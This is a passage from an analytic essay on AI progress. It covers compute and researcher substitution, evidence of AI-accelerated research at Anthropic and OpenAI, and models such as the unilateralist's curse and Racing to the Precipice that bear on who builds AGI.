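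This gets some support from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. Some of that gain came from methods tuned to that one model and those chips, so the speedrun probably overstates how much general knowledge the volunteers produced.

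METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the speedrun to estimate the cost of know-how. After interviewing two leading contributors, it estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 70 such steps and costs about $175,000. METR regards the estimate as very uncertain. The figure also leaves out the cost of testing at full size, which would make up most of the total for a large model. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

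Some know-how also gets counted as spending. Training on more and faster chips takes constant engineering to keep the chips from sitting idle while they wait for data from one another. Suppose a company builds a cluster ten times as large and keeps its chips just as busy as before. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, an outsider would record a large growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although the engineers had to invent a good deal to manage it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also notes that a leading company may keep its innovations to itself, and estimates based on published models miss those.

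### Whether researchers can replace compute

Someone with brilliant staff and few chips needs to know how far one can stand in for the other. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

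F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the researchers' labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent.

When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Below one, they are complements, and adding researchers while compute stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. In the bottleneck model, σ is zero. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes the product K^γ × L^(1−γ).

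For example, suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and a laboratory then hires a hundred times as many researchers without buying more compute.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort after the hiring |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 (it can never exceed 2) |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu calculated from the size of that shift that σ was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

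They then replaced compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a laboratory can run. This number may matter more to a laboratory than raw calculations, because each such experiment takes more compute as models grow. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

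The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

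The second assumption describes the work better, since researchers have to check whether an idea that helps a small model still helps a large one. But good researchers can often predict from small trials how a large model will turn out, so a σ of zero seems too pessimistic. A value somewhat below one would fit the history of GPT-3, where a capable staff could not have learned the effects of scale without paying to train a large model.

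Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves explosively without more chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is below one, such an explosion requires each discovery to make the next considerably easier. They find that implausible, because if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could set off the same explosion.

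### AI research at Anthropic

By 2026 these were practical questions, because AI systems had begun to do some of the research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined internal records at Anthropic, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

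METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain about its broader judgement, and its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

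METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so something else had caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times.

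Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight because the staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

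Both figures could be roughly right if research tasks are complements. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the work instantaneous. People still have to do the other 40 per cent, so the project runs only 2.5 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model on this idea, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. In the model, progress in AI helps by getting more work from each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could slow research even if AI did every task.

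In a July 2026 note, METR used similar production functions to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code they wrote. One version gave a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR also noted that the real gain may be smaller, because AI may write longer code for the same function and much of the new code may be for minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, some of the know-how behind the acceleration is simple enough to copy from a description.

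Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other weaknesses that METR mentions. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's statement about training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff while its training runs grow at the old rate. But it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI, and 80 per cent may be too high.

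### AI research at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report estimating how often its coding agents finished research tasks without help. These agents are AI systems that work through a job in many steps, writing and running code as they go.

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| 2 to 4 hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
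| 4 to 8 hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. If staff learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rates would rise even if the agents hadn't changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may account for part of the increase. If staff began assigning harder tasks, the rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

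Completing half of the tasks is also a low standard for reliable work. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A common extrapolation from test scores predicts task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that tests with clear right answers are a poor guide to messy research. The comparison weakens forecasts of imminent full automation more than the evidence of a speed-up, since an assistant that fails often can still save time if its failures are easy to spot.

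OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and 30 per cent of its compute. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would miss a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues, as one would expect if experiments were the scarcer input.

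Until recently, a rich company could increase its research labour only by hiring from a small pool of specialists. Now it can also buy compute to run AI agents that do some of that work, so spending more can partly make up for a shortage of know-how. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September.

The important ideas came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working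 on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

OpenAI's overall pace has changed less than Anthropic's appears to have. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the researchers had been given more compute as well as better agents.

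### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives pretraining losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models.

OpenAI's figures show the loss falling much more steeply in 2026 than in the years before. Scaling laws alone would predict a slowdown.

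The change looks sharp partly because the earlier period was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI had little unseen code to test on, and after GPT-4 it changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect comparisons with the older models.

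OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR estimates that AI played the larger role at Anthropic. Both may be true, since they concern different companies and different measures, but OpenAI's explanation shows that progress can accelerate sharply while researchers use AI assistants, without the assistants being the main cause.

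### Are fundamental ideas still missing?

Some researchers think the approaches whose progress is being debated here will fall short of AGI. Three quarters of the respondents to AAAI's survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce it, and several well-known researchers have said what they think is missing.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that solving a hard problem is weaker evidence of a general ability to think in a language model than in a person. People have no other way to solve such a problem, but a language model has absorbed an enormous record of other people's thinking. He held that researchers still lacked some of the ideas behind the human ability to create new concepts from little data, and he defended that view again in 2025.

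Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models learn too little about the physical world from predicting words. He wants machines to learn world models, which predict the consequences of actions in abstract terms without filling in every detail. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that aims to build them.

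In the November 2025 interview in which he spoke of a return to research, Sutskever complained that models generalise much worse than people. A student can learn a skill from far fewer examples than a model needs. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, so he thought researchers would find the missing idea fairly soon.

Later events count heavily against the strongest version of this view, that existing methods cannot produce original intellectual work. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began to produce groundbreaking results. It settled questions that mathematicians on the staff had thought about for years, which a system that only reassembled known answers could not have done.

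A narrower version of the case still holds. Benson-Tilsen's argument was about the ability to invent the concepts that make a new field, which is different from solving a problem that people have posed. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas in their models. Sutskever's point about efficiency also holds, since a model that does excellent mathematics may still have needed far more examples than a mathematician. LeCun's objection matters less for AGI defined by intellectual work than for robots, though plenty of intellectual work depends on understanding physical things.

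The history of reasoning models suggests that better methods matter even while spending grows. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it by rewarding chains that lead to correct results. The first appeared in September 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained 6 points a year before then and have gained 14 a year since. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and this steady growth cannot explain why the gains sped up.

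Even this came partly from greater spending. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that at about the same time, developers also began using much more compute to run models and to train them by reward. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The new method made it worth spending money on compute where adding more had previously helped little, much as the transformer had done seven years earlier.

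If another such idea is missing, it is as likely to make AGI cheaper as to make it possible. OpenAI thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession, as early as 2027, because deep learning, like mathematics, has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. One of its pretraining researchers told the company that he was better than AI agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

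## How the number of able developers and their willingness decide who builds AGI

An idea that made AGI cheaper would also increase the number of developers able to build it. Suppose there are N such developers, and each independently decides to go ahead with probability p. The chance that they all decline is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one builds AGI is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05, this gives:

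| Able developers (N) | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 50 | 92% |

The same formula gave the odds for Goertzel's dozen teams, but the 5 per cent is now the chance that a team able to succeed decides to try, rather than the chance that a team already trying will succeed.

Know-how and compute determine N, the number of developers able to build AGI, and willingness determines p, the chance that each of them does. When N is zero, willingness is irrelevant, as it was for Lenat and DARPA in the 1980s. The larger N is, the smaller p must be to keep AGI unlikely. To keep the chance that at least one developer builds it below 10 per cent, p must be below about 2 per cent with five able developers and below about 0.2 per cent with fifty.

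For small p the formula is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the result depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of developers who are both able and willing. This is a version of the product model. Halving the number of able developers does about as much to prevent AGI as halving the chance that each one is willing.

Developers can also change their minds. If five of them reconsider every year for ten years, and each year's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92 per cent, the same as for fifty developers deciding once.

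An average p can hide large differences in willingness. Suppose four of the five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of going ahead and the fifth has a 21 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 24 per cent, but the fifth developer is among those who go ahead in 87 per cent of the cases where anyone does. When several groups are able to build AGI, identifying the most willing one helps more in predicting who will build it than knowing the average.

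### When decisions are correlated

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, compete for the same investors and may be subject to the same laws. Suppose the general mood is equally likely to be cautious or competitive, and each developer goes ahead with probability 1 per cent in a cautious mood and 9 per cent in a competitive one. The average is still 5 per cent.

| Able developers | Independent | Shared mood | All decide alike |
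|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 69% | 5% |

Correlation between developers' decisions lowers the chance that at least one will go ahead, because developers tend to be willing in the same circumstances. The effect is small for five developers and large for fifty. If they all decide alike, adding more developers doesn't change that chance.

But the table holds the average fixed, and whatever makes developers' decisions correlated often changes the average too. A developer that would have declined if it were alone may go ahead because it expects a rival to. Then p rises with N, and the chance that somebody builds AGI grows faster than the simple formula predicts. ChatGPT's release in 2022, for example, made all the large companies more willing at once.

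### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-intentioned people can have a p above zero for a project that everyone would regret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, trace this to honest mistakes. They imagine that twenty nations can each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that the harm would exceed the benefit, but one disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet by almost a degree.

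In their model, a project has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and each agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single agent acts with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and at least one of N agents acts with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. This is the N-and-p model, with p now derived from how bad the project is and how much people misjudge it.

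Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1.

| Agents able to act | Chance that somebody acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

The agents are unbiased on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that every other bidder thinks the winner may have paid too much.

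Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two to hunt and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

The model does not imply that AGI is a bad idea. If a project would do more good than harm, having more agents able to do it helps, because one of them will go ahead even if several are too cautious. The curse applies only if AGI would do more harm than good, in which case each additional able developer makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge this.

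How well the model fits AI depends on whether developers meet its conditions. Every agent must be able to act whatever the others think, which is true of AI developers unless a government stops them. The agents' errors must also be at least partly independent. AI developers share much of their evidence, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. Finally, the model assumes that everyone wants the common good and that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. AI developers often don't meet these conditions, because a company can expect to profit from AGI and may think it safe in its own hands but dangerous in a rival's. Both motives raise p above what honest error would produce.

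The curse can also work in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a project that needs them all. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. An agreement not to build AGI would face the same problem if it took effect only once every able developer had signed, because the developer most optimistic about AGI could block it by refusing to sign.

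### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest of the three methods they describe is to share data and arguments until the disagreement goes away. But talking takes time, the information may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

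An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth because they know that winning means everyone else valued it less. Similarly, an agent considering acting alone should ask what the project is probably worth, given that all the others have decided against it. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 with two agents, or above 1 with four.

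With four agents and a true value of −1, the correction cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the true value is +1, somebody still acts 94 per cent of the time, so the correction rarely blocks a beneficial action. It is hard to apply, though, because few people can put a number on the value of AGI, let alone describe the distribution of their own errors.

The remaining approach is for agents to keep their opinions but let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If five agents vote on the project worth −1, it goes ahead about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each decides alone. Where a vote is impossible, each agent can guess the result and act on it. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though groups are unlikely to adopt that rule.

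American biologists tried something like this in 1974. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among those who can carry it out will exclude these people and so favour the project. This problem seems especially serious for AI. Yudkowsky made a related argument about which researchers remained in AGI. If sceptics never learn to build AGI, N and p are not independent, and the able developers are more willing than a random group of experts would be.

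Critics object that people who defied the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful corrective.

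The objection seems weaker for AGI than for leaks or scientific heresies. Most of the mavericks people now admire could have been wrong, and others would still have survived to learn from the mistake. If a developer wrongly thinks its AGI is safe, others may not get that chance. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that people mistakenly apply the curse to agents of every kind. Agents who correct for being the most optimistic largely escape it. Whether AI developers make that correction is a matter of willingness, and being able to build AGI doesn't make them any more likely to do it.

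### Racing to the Precipice

So far the only choice has been whether to go ahead. Developers also choose how carefully to proceed, and care can cost them the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a contest among n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

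c − s

and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In one example, a careful team always chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a careless team with a capability of 1.0 always chooses 0.1.

| | Careful team's score | Careless team's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
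|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities close | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Careless team | 90% |
| Abilities far apart | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Careful team | 20% |

The careless team wins whenever it trails the careful team in capability by less than 0.7, the difference between their safety levels. How careful each team is therefore affects who builds AGI only when their abilities are close. Otherwise, the more capable team builds it.

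In the paper itself, the teams all weigh risk in the same way and adjust their safety to the competition until none can gain by changing its choice alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

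How much the teams cut safety depends on what they know. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

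If all teams know each other's capability, the strongest team has to worry only about the runner-up, which is behind by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up s(1 − e), so overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

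In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability, written x below.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)μ^n] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n] |

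Setting μ = 2 gives the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. More information does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing can't tell when the race is close, so they have less reason to skimp on safety.

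Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the leading team is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are two. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the added competition. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

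In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins when teams know their own capability. Rivals affect only how much safety it gives up. Suppose the careful team in the first example, with its lead of 0.2, faced an equally flexible rival at e = 1. It would cut its safety to 0.2 and win, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could be completely safe and still win. The two versions of the model therefore predict different winners in a close race, but close races are dangerous in both. Actual developers probably fall somewhere in between, since a company's attitude to risk is partly habit and partly a response to its competitors.

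In the formula c − s, every precaution slows a team down. A reader of *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective. For example, a program that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. If the objection is right, competition would not push s all the way to zero, but it could still lead teams to drop precautions that protect only outsiders.

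The finding about information may matter more now than when the paper appeared. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Since then, developers have become able to predict part of their own progress from scaling laws and to see roughly how their rivals are doing from published test scores. In the model, each kind of knowledge increases the danger.

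### How know-how spreads

The number of able developers rarely stays the same for long. Publication increases it most directly, because it makes one team's discovery available to everyone. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a Dr. Good, who discovers and publishes the principles of AI but waits to build a superintelligence until he has tested its safety. A Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them immediately. The post concludes that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, though it allows that this matters less if AI advances slowly and is easy to control. Publication increases N without changing Dr. Good's p, and the larger N is, the more willing the most willing developer is likely to be.

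People who change jobs take with them know-how that papers leave out. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, written early in the Cold War, Norbert Wiener recalls that Renaissance Venice had emigrant craftsmen murdered to keep its monopolies. Wiener, a mathematician who had worked on military projects, mocked the belief that Americans were the sole owners of "know-how". The atomic bomb had depended on Niels Bohr from Denmark, Enrico Fermi from Italy and Leo Szilard from Hungary, whom the Nazi threat had brought together. The expertise that came to America with such people could also move to other countries.

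A rival can also copy a model instead of learning how to develop one. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it. A rival without the file can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Both methods transfer more ability than understanding, so a group that has only copied a model may be unable to build the next one. If AGI requires a further advance, copying therefore adds fewer developers to N than it seems to.

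Secrecy slows this spread, but it also wastes effort. During the war, Wiener found that his own work and at least two unrelated military projects needed the same equation. None could learn of the others' results, so solving it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries, which delayed the work by six months to a year or more. Wiener was complaining about this waste, but his story also suggests that a secret method may not stay exclusive, because other competent people working on similar problems will find it themselves. He thought that any scientific secret gets out eventually and that a decade is a long time to keep one.

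### Knowing that it can be done

Wiener argued that by using the atomic bomb, the United States gave away the most important secret about it, which was that it could be built. He compared this to codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that a message is not gibberish. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. Since many countries had able scientists and good laboratories, he expected others to build a bomb within a few years.

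The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This fits his prediction but doesn't prove his explanation, because Soviet spies had also obtained details of the American design. Knowing that a bomb is possible also doesn't provide the means to make one. Gwern quotes a story from the physicist Edward Teller, in which Bohr said in 1939 that separating the necessary uranium would mean turning the country into a gigantic factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, he told Teller that they had done just that.

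A demonstration can raise both N and p, because it shows researchers which approaches to abandon and gives backers a reason to pay. But it seems to spread a technology quickly only when it also settles whether the result is worth having. After Hiroshima, no government doubted that the bomb worked or was worth having. Gwern applied Wiener's remark to GPT-3, which rivals were slow to copy, but those rivals could still doubt that its abilities would continue to grow or would ever be worth the money.

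### A falling threshold and a rising frontier

As hardware and methods improve, people need less skill and money to reach any given level of AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in a book chapter on AI and global risk, argued that the minimum understanding needed to build AI falls as computers get faster. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error and no understanding. He later turned the worry into a joke, Moore's law of mad science, named after the rule of thumb about the growth of computer chips. It says that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every 18 months (quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*).

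Nobody has measured either number in the joke, but taking it literally shows how a slowly falling threshold can rapidly increase N. If the threshold fell by one IQ point every 18 months, it would drop from 160 to 150 in 15 years. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160, and about one in 2,300 scores above 150. The number of people who qualify would rise nearly fourteenfold, because many more people score just below a high threshold than above it.

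The costs of AI can be estimated more seriously. If chips improve at Epoch AI's rate and methods at Ho and colleagues' rate, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.7 each year, while the cost of the largest training runs rises by a factor of 3.5. The table shows costs if all these trends continue, starting from a run that costs $1 billion today.

| | Today | In 4 years |
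|---|---|---|
| Matching today's strongest model | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Training the strongest model of the day | $1 billion | $150 billion |

If methods improve only twofold a year, the $5 million becomes about $13 million, which many universities could still raise. The calculation also assumes that the better methods are public. If developers keep them secret, outsiders have to pay more.

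In his chapter, Yudkowsky did not foresee how expensive it would become to build the most advanced models. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need large, visible plants, and thought people lacked only the knowledge to build AI, since computers were already everywhere. That may be true of reproducing an old model, but the strongest models now need enormous data centres, much as nuclear weapons need large plants.

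N is therefore small if AGI requires the largest training runs of its day. The few developers who can afford those runs are also likely to have a high p, because an organisation that can raise $150 billion has usually persuaded its backers that it intends to use the money.

Rising costs at the frontier keep N small only temporarily. Once a first developer has built AGI, the cost of matching it starts to fall at the same rate as the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance. On these trends, an AGI that cost $150 billion to train would cost about $3 billion to match three years later, and rivals would by then know that AGI was possible.

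## Who leads in 2026 and what the others lack

Developers willing to build AGI are easier to count than those able to, because willing developers usually announce their aim. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, almost all in the United States or allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Comparing these lists with the leaders of 2026 gives some idea of how far willingness took these developers.

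### Would-be builders in 2017 and 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched journals, conference proceedings, earlier surveys, the web, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project if it said it was building AGI, or something equivalent such as a simulated human brain, and had shown signs of activity in the previous three years. They searched mainly in English and used only public information, so they treat their count of 72 projects as a minimum.

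Most of the apparent growth came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017, which raises that year's total to at least 70. The number of willing groups had therefore hardly changed in three years.

| Approximate full-time staff | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 (Microsoft Research AI, Vicarious) |
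| 50 or more | 4 (DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain, Human Brain Project) |

The United States had 32 of the projects, China five and Britain four. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out of the count another 39 groups that described their work as AGI but showed little sign of doing AGI research.

Only two of the 72 projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, are among the leaders in December 2026, and both were already on the 2017 list. A generous count would add Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which had AGI projects in 2020 and still develop large models, for a total of six. The 72 also include Goertzel's OpenCog, Voss's AGi3 and Lenat's Cyc, whose founders wanted AGI at least as much as anyone at OpenAI did.

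Size was a better predictor of which projects would lead than enthusiasm, since two of the four largest became leaders and none of the other 68 did so under its own name. But a large budget was not enough for the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate and study the brain. It had about €600 million over ten years, while OpenAI had received only about $130 million in donations before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The European project ended in 2023 with brain atlases and simulation software, but nothing resembling general intelligence. It is an imperfect example of a well-funded project with a weak method, because many of its scientists were more interested in neuroscience and medicine than in AGI.

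EleutherAI knew how to build a large language model but lacked the compute to match GPT-3. Volunteers started the group in July 2020 to make a free equivalent of GPT-3, using the method OpenAI had published. By February 2022 they had trained a working model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, on chips lent by a cloud company.

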